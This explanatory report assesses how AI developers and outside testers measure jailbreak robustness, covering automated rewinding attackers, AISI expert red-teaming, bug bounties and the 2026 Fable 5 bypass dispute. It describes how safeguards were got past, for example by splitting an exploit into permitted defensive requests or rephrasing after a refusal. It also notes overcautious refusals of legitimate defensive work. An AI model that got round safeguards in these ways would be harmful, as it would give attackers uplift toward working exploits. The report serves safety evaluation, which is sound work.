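Anthropic revised the evaluation, which it calls rewind-attacker, for the release of Fable 5.1 in September 2026. Each task runs in an isolated environment and has a goal that a program can check, such as encrypting a folder of files. A convincing but useless answer therefore fails, which avoids the main problem with the judges in academic experiments. A model can sometimes satisfy a check through a shortcut, so Anthropic also uses a separate grader to look for cheating. However, the check can understate the help an attacker gets, because a run that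 completes nine of ten steps counts as a failure.

Anthropic removed two tasks, added seven, upgraded the grader and gave every model eight runs. The earlier 5% therefore can't be compared with the new scores, and Anthropic reran Fable 5 alongside Fable 5.1. It found the newer model "comparably robust". Fable 5.1 could still be less safe because it is better at cyberattacks, so each successful jailbreak could help an attacker more.

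### Flags that come late

Anthropic also checked how often Fable 5's classifiers detect offensive cybersecurity work when nobody is trying to hide it. It used ExploitBench, a benchmark in which a model tries to turn 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working exploits. The classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts (99.3%), on average after 27 of a possible 300 turns.

A flag at turn 27 can stop the rest of the work, but the user already has the output of the earlier turns. How much this matters depends on how far the model has got. ExploitBench divides an exploit into 16 measurable stages, from reaching the flawed code to taking full control of the program, and the flag rate alone doesn't show how many stages the model had completed. Turn 27 is also an average, which could hide a wide spread. If half the flags came at turn 4 and half at turn 50, the average would be the same,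 but the later flags would be much more worrying.

Anthropic concludes that Fable 5 gives no uplift over Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, because the classifiers fire consistently and the weaker model then takes over. This assumes that Fable 5's early turns contribute little, which could be false if it works out the key idea before a classifier fires and leaves Opus 4.8 only the routine part. Such help could matter a lot, since without safeguards the model underlying Fable 5 reached an average of 10.75 stages, compared with 5.56 for Opus 4.8. Anthropic could test the assumption by letting Opus 4.8 continue from the point where each classifier fires and comparing its scores with those it gets when it starts alone.

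The first turns of an attack may consist of reading code and looking for errors, which defenders also do routinely. A classifier that flagged this activity would produce many more false positives than one that flagged only later turns.

### OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's best-known robustness result covers less of the system because it comes from the test described earlier, which did not include classifiers. In that test, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of a fixed set of cybersecurity jailbreaks and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI's 95% confidence intervals are 88.4% to 94.4% for Astra and 53.9% to 64.1% for Sol, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

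The choice of prompts probably explains part of the gap in refusal rates between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, since OpenAI's automated attackers aimed the prompts at earlier GPT models. The effect is likely greatest in biology, where GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% of high-risk jailbreaks and Astra refused 97.3%.

More usefully, half the test's prompts came from a held-out attacker, one that OpenAI had not used to produce training data. A model that had only learned to recognise patterns in the training attacker's prompts should do worse on that half. The 91.5% figure combines both halves, so it doesn't show whether Astra did worse on the held-out attacker's prompts.

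High refusal rates can also reflect a general tendency to refuse, even when the request is legitimate. OpenAI notes that this may explain some of the higher scores of GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model that refused 87.5% of the cybersecurity prompts.

OpenAI's second test uses attackers that adapt over several turns. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of n attempts, so the score cannot rise as n grows. This is closer to what a persistent attacker would experience. Astra again did better than its predecessors. These results may not apply to the later GPT-6.2 Astra. The recent updates on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page include cards for GPT-6 Cyber and GPT-6.1 Terra, but none for GPT-6.2 Astra.

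### Why the companies' percentages can't be compared

Astra's 91.5% and Fable 5's 5% come from very different tests. Subtracting Astra's figure from 100% and comparing the resulting 8.5% with 5% therefore does not show that Fable 5 is harder to jailbreak.

| Result | What the percentage counts | Safeguards under test | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5: 5% completed | Short cyber tasks, with up to 400 turns each | Refusals and classifiers | Adapts and can rewind |
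| Fable 5: 99.3% flagged | Benchmark attempts of up to 300 turns | Classifiers | None |
| GPT-6 Astra: 91.5% refused | Prompts from a fixed set | Refusals only | Wrote the prompts in advance to beat older models |

The test set-up can affect the measured success rate of jailbreaks more than the model does. Suppose 8.5% of jailbreak prompts succeed against a hypothetical model with no classifiers. If an attacker can try 20 independent prompts for each goal, at least one will work 83% of the time. If the attacker gets a single try and must also get past a classifier that stops 95% of successful jailbreaks, the rate falls to about 0.4%. A company could truthfully publish any of these three rates for the same model.

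Anthropic and OpenAI both use ExploitBench, but their results are hard to compare because they measured different things. Anthropic counted how often Fable 5's classifiers detected an undisguised attempt, while OpenAI checked whether known jailbreaks let Astra produce a working exploit. Other figures are hard to interpret even on their own. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of previous models. That increase could come from better detection or from a wider safety margin, and OpenAI acknowledges that the measures can create friction for harmless users.

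The main strength of automated testing is that a company can run the same test on different models, which makes comparisons between its own models much more reliable. Anthropic could change its tasks and then run the new version on several models, which would be slow and expensive with human testers.

### Known attacks and new ones

OpenAI also ran automated tests on Astra with its full safeguards. Regression tests, which repeat known jailbreaks to check that they still fail, found no material decline. Previously reported cyber jailbreaks produced no qualifying exploits on ExploitBench, and neither did systematic variations of established attacks. But when OpenAI searched for new techniques, it found additional jailbreaks that obtained help with developing exploits, and it then added measures against them.

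Developers repair the weaknesses they know about, so a good regression result is roughly what one should expect and mostly confirms that the repairs still work. The same caution applies to an outside test in which Fable 5 complied with none of the harmful single-message requests when tested with 30 public jailbreaks. Anthropic's rewinding attacker, which could change its approach, still completed 5% of its tasks.

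Searching for new attacks provides better evidence, but its value depends on the effort put into the search. One part of OpenAI's search took an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to running one Nvidia A100 chip for about 23 years. This estimate includes only the computation for the model under attack. Much of the internal red-teaming was also done with access to Astra's private reasoning and OpenAI's internal safeguard policies, which outsiders lack. A search that finds nothing is more reassuring when it has these advantages, but an outsider could still think of an attack that the automated attackers never tried.

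A different weakness of Anthropic's test is that the company controls the tasks, the attacker and the grader. It trained Fable 5's classifiers partly on attacks from its own automated red-teamers, and it developed the rewinding attacker as part of its work to improve those classifiers. Some of the fall to 5% may therefore come from the classifiers learning how this kind of attacker behaves. Anthropic is also trying to reduce the 5% further, and the more it tunes the safeguards against one test, the less well the score will predict how they perform against a different attacker. A separate result for a held-out attacker would help show how large this effect is.

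The rewinding attacker is probably weaker in some ways than a determined expert, because it runs on an older model than the one it attacks and has to stop after 400 turns. It is probably stronger in some ways than an ordinary user, because the published design includes no account closures, and a real user might have their account closed before triggering hundreds of blocks.

Tests with independent tasks and attackers can fill part of the gap. For Fable 5.1, Gray Swan wrote its own tasks and ran its own automated attacker, Shade. According to Anthropic, Shade obtained no working exploits in 24 scenarios, each containing one file of code with a known vulnerability. Shade also tried to get useful information on 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions, and succeeded on two of the dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones. The result on harmful questions is strong evidence against an easy,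 general weakness to Shade's methods, but the true success rate on similar questions could still be as high as about 3%.

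## Expert red-teaming, government testing and bug bounties

Developers ask people to try to break their safeguards, in addition to using automated attackers. An automated attacker such as Gray Swan's Shade works from strategies it has learned, but a human expert can notice an odd response and invent a new attack around it. Some testers work for governments and others for contracted security companies. Developers also run bug bounties, which are competitions that reward participants for jailbreaks that work.

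Most of these testers look for universal jailbreaks, and many report how much effort the search took. That effort is often more useful for judging a determined attacker's chances than a success rate on a fixed set of prompts.

### Time to a universal jailbreak

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) studied more than 30 advanced AI systems in its first two years. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), its testers found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards they tested. Because all of these systems would fail a pass-or-fail test, AISI compares how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. A jailbreak counts only if it produces answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

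AISI's best-known comparison covers two unnamed leading models released six months apart. Its experts needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the earlier model and more than seven hours on the later one, about 40 times as long. The attacks got the earlier model to comply with 98% of harmful requests and the later one with 89%. AISI cautions that these compliance rates don't measure whether the answers were accurate or whether a novice could use them.

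The safeguards had clearly improved, but the 40-fold increase also depends partly on which attacks were already public. AISI broke the earlier model with a publicly known attack but had to find a new one for the later model. If someone had already published an attack that worked on the later model, AISI might have needed only minutes there too. AISI spent the seven hours discovering the attack, and anyone who obtains it afterwards can break the model much faster until the developer fixes the weakness.

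AISI found differences of a similar size between developers, kinds of harm and forms of access.

| What AISI compared | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart (biological misuse) | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| Recent models from two developers (biological misuse) | 30 minutes | About 5 hours |
| Other harmful requests and biological misuse, on one model | 10 minutes | 5 hours |
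| An open-weight model and a well-defended closed one | 20 minutes | 5 hours |

Public accounts of the same model can conflict partly because safeguards are stronger against some kinds of harm than others. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his AISI team's work, Xander Davies (2025) said that developers had invested heavily in protecting against a narrow set of biological requests. A new model can therefore look very robust in its developer's system card, while people on social media quickly get it to produce other harmful content.

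More capable models are not necessarily harder to jailbreak. Using attacks from a public competition it ran with Gray Swan, AISI compared models' robustness with their scores on a test of difficult science questions. Those scores explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. AISI attributes most of the rest to how much effort developers put into their defences. It notes that a more capable model can be easier to attack if it can read a language or code that its classifier cannot.

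Davies calls attack time a "pretty rough metric". Each figure usually comes from one search by one team, so it depends partly on luck. The same experts might need three hours or 20 if they could forget what they had learned and start again. Testers also improve with practice and keep their old attacks. If attack times stayed at seven hours for two generations of models, the safeguards might still have improved, but no faster than the testers did.

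The times also describe experts. AISI expects that a novice would take far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack.

### GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6

In 2026, AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards after six hours of expert work. OpenAI reports that the jailbreak produced prohibited content for every malicious cyber query the company had supplied. It also worked in agentic settings, in which the model uses tools over many steps.

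OpenAI then changed the safeguards several times, but the version it gave AISI had a configuration problem, so the institute could not check whether the final set-up stopped the attack. Other outside experts tried to get past the cyber safeguards in separate campaigns, and OpenAI says the launch version blocked every serious jailbreak it had verified from them. This is good evidence that OpenAI fixed those weaknesses, but it doesn't show whether the final set-up stopped AISI's attack.

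AISI attacked GPT-5.6 in several rounds. After each one, OpenAI tried to fix what AISI had found, and AISI then attacked the improved system. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) states that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. Some worked throughout long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, without appearing to make the model less capable. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks AISI reported, but AISI expected more testing to find similar ones.

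OpenAI's automated search for universal jailbreaks on GPT-5.6, which used over 700,000 GPU-hours, gave a more favourable result. The company tested the best attack on CyberGym, a benchmark in which a model tries to reproduce known software vulnerabilities. With blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0% of tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the attack barely reduced the model's ability. With the safeguards on, the jailbroken model solved 10.0% of tasks at first and none after repairs.

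That final zero applies to one attack, and AISI's experts kept finding others. This suggests that OpenAI's fixes stopped particular techniques without removing the broader weakness behind them. It also suggests that human testers can still find attacks that a very large automated search misses, although AISI had unusually detailed information about the safeguards.

Four private organisations also red-teamed GPT-5.6 for more than a month, starting on June 3, 2026. OpenAI initially counted a technique as universal if it produced prohibited output on multiple examples, then tried it on longer tasks. This initial standard appears easier to meet than AISI's, so counts of "universal jailbreaks" from different groups of testers can't be compared directly. OpenAI says it fixed everything the four organisations found before launch.

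Safeguards against biological misuse look stronger. Persistent experts could get past GPT-5.5's own refusals, but OpenAI reports that its safety reasoner identified the relevant high-priority jailbreaks. The final system blocked all the serious jailbreaks that OpenAI had verified from those tests. This is consistent with AISI's finding the year before that biological safeguards took longer to bypass.

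### Interim findings on Fable 5

Anthropic gave AISI the launch version of Fable 5's cyber safeguards. AISI attacked them by hand and with automated methods, and had cybersecurity experts probe them. Within a few hours, its testers found a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions on subjects such as exploitation.

After about two more days, AISI had extended the attack to agentic work, where it sometimes got Fable 5 to carry out several malicious steps. AISI could not yet get the model to complete long tasks reliably. It was modifying the attack to try to do so, and was still testing when Anthropic released the model.

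Anthropic had said it expected the safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. They roughly met that expectation for long tasks, at least until AISI's interim report, but lasted only hours for single questions. Anthropic concluded that jailbreaking the safeguards is "extremely difficult, though not impossible". The evidence supports this much better for complete cyberattacks than for individual answers, which may be all an attacker needs if they already have most of the necessary skill.

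The difference between Fable 5's two days and GPT-5.5's six hours does not establish that Anthropic's safeguards are stronger, and AISI explicitly warned against using its Fable 5 times for such comparisons. The testing period was compressed, and AISI had to adapt its methods substantially to long agentic tasks. Some of the two days therefore went into developing methods that AISI could reuse on the next model, so it might bypass that model's safeguards sooner even if they were just as strong.

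Judging by the titles of its public red-team posts, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had not published a final result on Fable 5's safeguards by November 23, 2026, or any safeguard result for the later Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol, based partly on external jailbreak testing. AISI had broken GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards in every round of testing, so GPT-6 Astra could be much more robust and still be vulnerable to a universal jailbreak.

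### Bug bounties

Bounties can involve far more people than a government team has, with a wider range of ideas. In an early trial of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, 183 people spent over 3,000 hours attacking a prototype without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic opened a later version to a public challenge in early 2025, and a participant found a universal jailbreak.

The two events tested somewhat different systems. The prototype refused many more harmless requests, which probably made it harder to jailbreak. But the result also shows why one group's long, unsuccessful search is limited evidence about what the next group will find.

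Anthropic and Gray Swan ran two bounties on the newer cyber safeguards in 2026. In the public one, participants attacked Claude Opus 4.8, which was protected by defences similar to Fable 5's. By June 5 they had made about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic believes took around 1,000 hours of effort. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, but two task-specific jailbreaks succeeded, both on simpler tasks with more legitimate uses.

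Those totals work out to an average of 36 seconds per attempt. Many attempts were probably quick variations on earlier ones, so the 100,000 attempts may represent far fewer separate ideas. AISI's single-question jailbreak of Fable 5 took a few hours, but it might not have won this bounty, which required participants to get the model to complete a task.

The private bounty tested Fable 5 itself, and none of the 2,000 submissions succeeded. Anthropic then continued it as red-teaming paid by the hour, because the challenge was difficult and the company wanted to keep participants engaged. A bounty that pays only for success gives skilled people little reason to continue once success looks unlikely, so some of the failures in a very hard bounty may reflect people giving up early.

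Anthropic lists several reasons for caution about both competitions:

- Participants had no access to the programming interface, so they could not run highly automated attacks.
- They could not rewind a conversation after a block, as Anthropic's own automated attacker could.
- Identity checks and the short duration of the private bounty limited how many attempts Fable 5 faced.
- Opus 4.8 had the same classifier as Fable 5 but a different probe. Anthropic trained both probes on the same data, but each reads the activations of its own model.

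Under the rules, an attack also counted only if the tested model did all the key intellectual work in the task, though participants could use other models for help. An attacker who wants a working exploit has no reason to follow this restriction.

### What 2,000 failures can establish

A run of failures can give an upper limit on the success rate. Suppose the 2,000 submissions against Fable 5 were independent trials, each with the same probability p of success. The probability that all of them fail is (1 − p)^2000. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

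(1 − p)^2000 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/2000) ≈ 0.0015, or 0.15%

If the true success rate were above 0.15%, the chance of seeing no successes would have been less than 5%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials is a quick approximation that also gives 0.15% here.

At a success rate of 0.15% per attempt, an attacker would have a 53% chance of at least one success in 500 attempts and a 95% chance in 2,000. The real rate could be much lower, or even zero. The bounty's results are consistent both with a system that nobody could break this way and with one that the same people would probably break if they made another 2,000 attempts.

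The assumption of independence also makes the bound look tighter than it is. If 40 participants each submitted 50 versions of one idea, and all versions of an idea succeeded or failed together, the bounty would have tested only 40 ideas, and the upper bound would be about 7% per idea. Readers can't tell from the published total of 2,000 submissions how many different approaches participants tried.

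The number of people who tried may be a better guide to a new attacker's chance of success than the number of attempts. In the early trial of Constitutional Classifiers, 183 participants spent an average of about 16 hours each, and none found a universal jailbreak. Treating each person as one trial gives an upper bound of 1.6% on the success rate. That is compatible with as many as 160 successes if 10,000 similar people made a similar effort against the same system. Even one success could let others bypass the safeguards if that person published the method.

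Even this calculation assumes that later attackers resemble the participants. It doesn't account for someone with a rare skill, better tools or six months to work on an attack. If the private bounty excluded people who could automate their attacks, then 2,000 failures, or even 200,000, would provide almost no evidence of how well the safeguards resist automated attacks. To measure that, Anthropic would need to test attackers who can automate, as it did with its rewinding attacker.

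### Contracted testers and the disputed exploits

Contracted testing involves fewer people than a bug bounty, but each tester can spend days on one approach. To test Fable 5's safeguards, contracted testers mostly attacked a version of Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards, using example tasks that Anthropic wanted to block.

Trajectory Labs had the most success. It found a strategy that got Opus 4.8 to exploit a vulnerability in Firefox with the safeguards active. The company had developed this attack against an earlier version of the safeguards and took five days to adapt it to the launch version. It also found jailbreaks for several simpler tasks, but these did not work on other tasks.

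Trajectory then spent about five days on an automated technique that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had introduced in February 2026 and presented as a way to generate universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Trajectory got some answers to single questions and made limited progress on agentic tasks, but found no universal jailbreak. This is fairly encouraging evidence that the newer safeguards resist a method that had worked against strong defences. However, five days is not long, and AISI may have been better at using its own technique.

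Two other companies had less success. 10a Labs spent about 20 hours using established techniques to try to get help with ransomware, but failed. It found that the classifiers responded to the overall pattern of an operation once enough pieces appeared together, not just to suspicious words. ALICE found that the safeguards blocked borderline dual-use requests inconsistently, but it could not get the model to complete any of the tasks.

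Trajectory and 10a Labs also tested Fable 5.1 directly. 10a Labs sent over 6,700 automated and manual prompts and could not produce anything that an attacker could use as a weapon. Trajectory spent roughly 74 hours and made over 6,500 requests on tasks that each required a working exploit for a publicly documented vulnerability. It reported 11 candidate breaks across four tasks.

Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and concluded that Trajectory did not get a complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone in any of the 11 sessions. In one, the model had found and patched a vulnerability, which its policy permits. In the other 10, Trajectory had divided the work into defensive or educational requests that the policy also permits. Six of those 10 sessions produced no working exploit, and the other four produced one only with help from a less capable model.

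In three of the four cases, the weaker model assembled the exploit from material Fable 5.1 had supplied. In the fourth, Fable 5.1 wrote some of the components and ran them together, while the weaker model wrote the part that aimed the attack at its target. That case used Log4Shell, a vulnerability so well known that the uplift was probably small.

Anthropic argues that these four cases depended on the weaker model for the critical steps. Fable 5.1 was never given the target or the overall aim, and the safeguards blocked requests that stated the aim. Anthropic could block the permitted requests too, but many legitimate users would then lose ordinary defensive help. If a system answers a harmless question and someone later misuses the answer, the system has arguably not failed.

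The argument for counting these cases as bypasses is that the attacker ended up with a working exploit. Safeguards have a gap if they miss a harmful project that is split into harmless-looking parts. If only failures on single requests count, a developer can report that no safeguard failed even when an attacker used the model throughout a successful attack.

Whether Fable 5.1 provided uplift matters more than whether these were technically bypasses, and it can be tested. Anthropic expects that less capable models would produce comparable results without Fable 5.1. Testers of similar skill could attempt the same four tasks with the weaker model alone, using the same amount of time and manual work. Anthropic would be right that Fable 5.1 added little if they succeeded about as often, but if they rarely succeeded, its permitted answers must have contributed something important.

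Until someone runs that comparison, it is reasonable to summarize Trajectory's results as showing no working end-to-end exploit using Fable 5.1 alone, but they do include at least one exploit developed with its help.

### How testers differ from attackers

Testers often know far more about the safeguards than an attacker could. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's cooperation with AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. For AISI's tests of the biology safeguards in GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI provided unreleased prototypes, internal policies and model versions with some protections removed. It also disabled account bans for the testers and let them read the reasoning of its safety monitor.

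For GPT-5.6, OpenAI gave AISI the exact wording of its policies, the monitor's reasoning and live feedback on how the classifiers had labelled each exchange. An ordinary user may learn only that a safeguard has blocked the request. A tester who can see why a request was blocked can often work out what to change, so the same search could take an outsider much longer. The "hours" AISI needed are therefore a poor estimate of how long an attacker would need.

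This access makes testing more useful for fixing vulnerabilities. During the 2025 work, AISI wrote more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and the teams met about once a week. Some reports led OpenAI to retrain its classifiers. Others revealed product configuration errors that let harmful content in or out without triggering moderation. OpenAI corrected these errors, and AISI considered the complete system much stronger by the end.

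A reported attack time usually describes the system before it was repaired, so the released version should be harder to break with that particular attack. AISI's repeated success against GPT-5.6 suggests that a repaired system may be no harder to break with a new attack.

Towards the end of the 2025 tests, developing a universal jailbreak required sophisticated techniques and triggered many moderation flags. OpenAI also argues that if bans had been enabled, a real attacker would probably have lost their account because of these flags before the jailbreak was ready.

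This argument is strong for an attacker who develops a jailbreak from scratch on a single account, and weaker for one who spreads the work across several accounts. Flagging offers little protection against someone who receives a finished jailbreak, because most of the flags came from failed attempts during its development.

Testers also work under limits that attackers do not face. AISI had only a short period with Fable 5 before release, and 10a Labs spent only 20 hours on ransomware. Attackers can keep going for months and combine any models they can access. They can also keep a successful jailbreak secret, whereas testers report theirs so that the developer can fix it.

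The effect of these advantages and limits varies by attacker, so no single correction converts a tester's hours into an attacker's. AISI's times are probably far less than a novice with one account would need. They may be closer to what a well-funded group would need, since it could have comparable expertise and much more time, even without the inside information.

Release also quickly increases the effort spent attacking a model. If 1,000 people each spent one hour attacking a new model on its first day, they would match Anthropic's estimate of the total effort in its public bounty. They could share findings as they worked, and some would use automated tools that the bounty did not allow.

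## The Claude Fable 5 bypass reports of 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, after government and contracted testers had probed its safeguards for weeks. Within three days, a well-known jailbreaker announced a bypass, researchers at Amazon reported another, and the US government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw the model worldwide. Anthropic restored it on July 1 with a stricter classifier.

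### Pliny the Liberator's claim

Shortly after the launch, Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous figure known for jailbreaking AI models, announced on X that a method using several AI agents had "liberated" Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek, Pliny's screenshots appeared to show useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. Pliny also published what was allegedly the model's system prompt, the instructions a developer gives a model before a conversation starts.

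Anthropic denied that this was a jailbreak, partly by applying the strict definition described earlier, under which coaxing a model past its refusals does not count. It also said that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information. A wider review of recent usage found no sign that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to produce genuinely dangerous content.

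The claim that the outputs came from another model is plausible because a conversation that starts with Fable 5 can fall back to Claude Opus 4.8 and so contain answers from the weaker model. If that explains the screenshots, the classifiers worked as intended. However, Anthropic was judging its own product, and in its usage review it could find only the misuse that its monitoring could detect.

Screenshots are also weak evidence, because they rarely establish which model wrote an answer and most readers can't tell whether a technical answer is correct. Pliny's posts are reasonable evidence that a skilled person could get Fable 5 to continue after a refusal, which Anthropic accepted as a longstanding weakness of nearly all language models. They are much weaker evidence that anyone could get serious help with an attack.

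People other than Pliny also found bypasses. 0DIN, a company that collects jailbreaks through a bug bounty, counted 11 that worked on Fable 5, compared with 91 on Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. The drop is encouraging, but the suspension cut 0DIN's testing short after about three days, and the company treats 11 as a minimum. The count also doesn't measure how much any of the 11 would have helped an attacker.

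### From Amazon's report to the suspension

Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and sells access to its models. Soon after Fable 5's release, Amazon researchers testing the model found a way to get cybersecurity help that its safeguards were supposed to block, and Amazon told Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, give the fullest account of what happened next. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials arranged for another purpose. The officials encouraged him to raise it with the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did that day. He also told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every leading company's models, not just Anthropic's.

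An Amazon spokesperson said only that governments often seek the company's advice on security risks and that it does not share the details. Fortune (2026) reported that it was unclear whether Amazon had tested Fable 5 on its own initiative, though an unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked for Amazon's feedback. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five companies besides Amazon contacted senior officials that Thursday evening and Friday morning.

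Accounts of Friday, June 12 conflict. David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a national security threat but giving no details. An official told Axios that the two sides had already talked for hours that morning. The two sides may therefore be describing different parts of the same day, and they disagree mainly over how much Anthropic knew when it declined.

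The export control letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. The programmer Simon Willison ran a script that sent Fable 5 a short message about once a minute, and it recorded the first failure at 9:59 p.m. (Willison, 2026).

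### What the government wanted

The government's main argument was that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so a failure of Fable 5's safeguards would give the public the hacking abilities that Anthropic had restricted to a small group of defenders. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports that Sacks also accused the company of putting a consumer product ahead of safety after it had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon. In his view, a bypass that let people operate such a weapon had to be serious.

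This is a fair challenge to a company that had stressed how dangerous the model could be. But it holds only if Amazon's technique gave access to the dangerous abilities, which Anthropic denied. A weakness in a model's safeguards doesn't necessarily expose everything the model can do.

It was also unclear what Anthropic had to do to get the controls lifted, because officials described at least three different conditions:

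- Sacks said the administration wanted Anthropic to repair the reported jailbreak, after which it would lift the controls.
- An official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks.
- According to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass.

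Anthropic could plausibly meet the first condition by training a classifier on the reported technique. It had no control over the second. The third was probably impossible, since many AI security experts say that every current model can be jailbroken in some way and that no technical fix is known. The day after the controls took effect, Zvi Mowshowitz of the newsletter thezvi wrote that this was the central question. He thought Anthropic could block one exploit quickly but could never guarantee that nobody would find another.

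In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic objects to recalling a widely used product over a narrow jailbreak and argues that applying this standard to every company would essentially halt new releases. It supports giving the government power to block unsafe models, but through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

Jailbreaks may not have been the government's only concern. Semafor reported that the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said officials had not raised this suspicion in their talks about the jailbreak. The Washington Post reported that the National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 was released. The severity of the government's response is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous Amazon's technique was.

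### What the Amazon report showed

Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's request and believed she was the only outside expert who had. She has worked on bug bounties and export controls for years, and told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers used open-source software with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws.

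This design lets researchers check the model's answers because they already know where the flaws are. The planted flaws are particularly useful because the public ones could have been in the model's training data. But neither kind shows how well Fable 5 would find an unknown flaw in carefully maintained software, which would worry defenders far more.

Fable 5 identified some of the flaws and, for one of them, also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit it. On June 12, Anthropic described only "previously known, minor vulnerabilities". It mentioned the exploit in its fuller account on June 30.

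The exploit makes the case harder to dismiss because Anthropic's policy classes exploit development as high-risk dual use, which Fable 5's classifiers are supposed to block. The company called the reported behaviour borderline and said it involved only routine defensive work. That description fits the search for flaws better than it fits the exploit, although defenders do write exploits to check that a repair works.

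### The test on weaker models

Anthropic then checked whether other models could do the same. It reports that many less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

This is strong evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report gave an attacker no uplift. Anthropic ran the test itself and had an obvious interest in the result, but it named the models, so Amazon or the government could repeat the test. Both had reviewed the evidence with Anthropic by the time it published the findings.

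The test shows less about what the technique could do on harder problems, because a task that every model can solve can't show which model is more capable. Suppose Anthropic assembled 50 difficult flaws, of which Mythos 5 could find 40 and Opus 4.8 could find 10. If Fable 5 found close to 40 with Amazon's technique, the technique would give the public much of Mythos 5's ability. If it found about 10, there would be little reason for concern. Anthropic's published comparison used only the flaws in Amazon's report, so it can't distinguish between these possibilities.

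### Disagreement among outside experts

Moussouris thought the export controls were a mistake and that the researchers had not bypassed a guardrail. In her view, they had asked for the kind of help that defenders need every day, and Anthropic could not remove that capability without making the model worse at defence.

Her argument about the value of this help is stronger than her argument about the word "bypass". Fable 5 first refused the researchers' request to review the same code for security problems, then gave them similar help after they changed the request. That is a bypass under the broad definition, even if the refusal was overcautious. The help was also dual use. Kahn (2026) points out in Fortune that an attacker could use the same process to find weaknesses.

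About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports their main argument, that models like Fable 5 are "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but not uniquely so. The signatories had practical experience with competing models, but Moussouris noted that they had not read Amazon's report. Their letter is therefore useful evidence about what other models could do, but it does not independently confirm Amazon's findings.

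Anthropic's critics were concerned about its conduct as well as the technique. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company had been "overly confident", and that the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing the problem as isolated. Mowshowitz also thought Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down, though he did not think there had been a jailbreak. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, he argues that the White House needs the power to demand a takedown when it has a good reason, and deserves some deference when it asserts an emergency.

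That position is reasonable, because a short voluntary pause would have harmed Anthropic far less than a suspension of more than two weeks and would have given both sides time to examine the report. But it would also have set a precedent for withdrawing a model over a minor finding, and Anthropic says the government gave it only verbal evidence.

### The repair and its cost

Talks in Washington had stalled by June 16. On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable 5's "alignment" with US interests. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future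 models and began work with Amazon and others on a shared scheme for rating jailbreaks.

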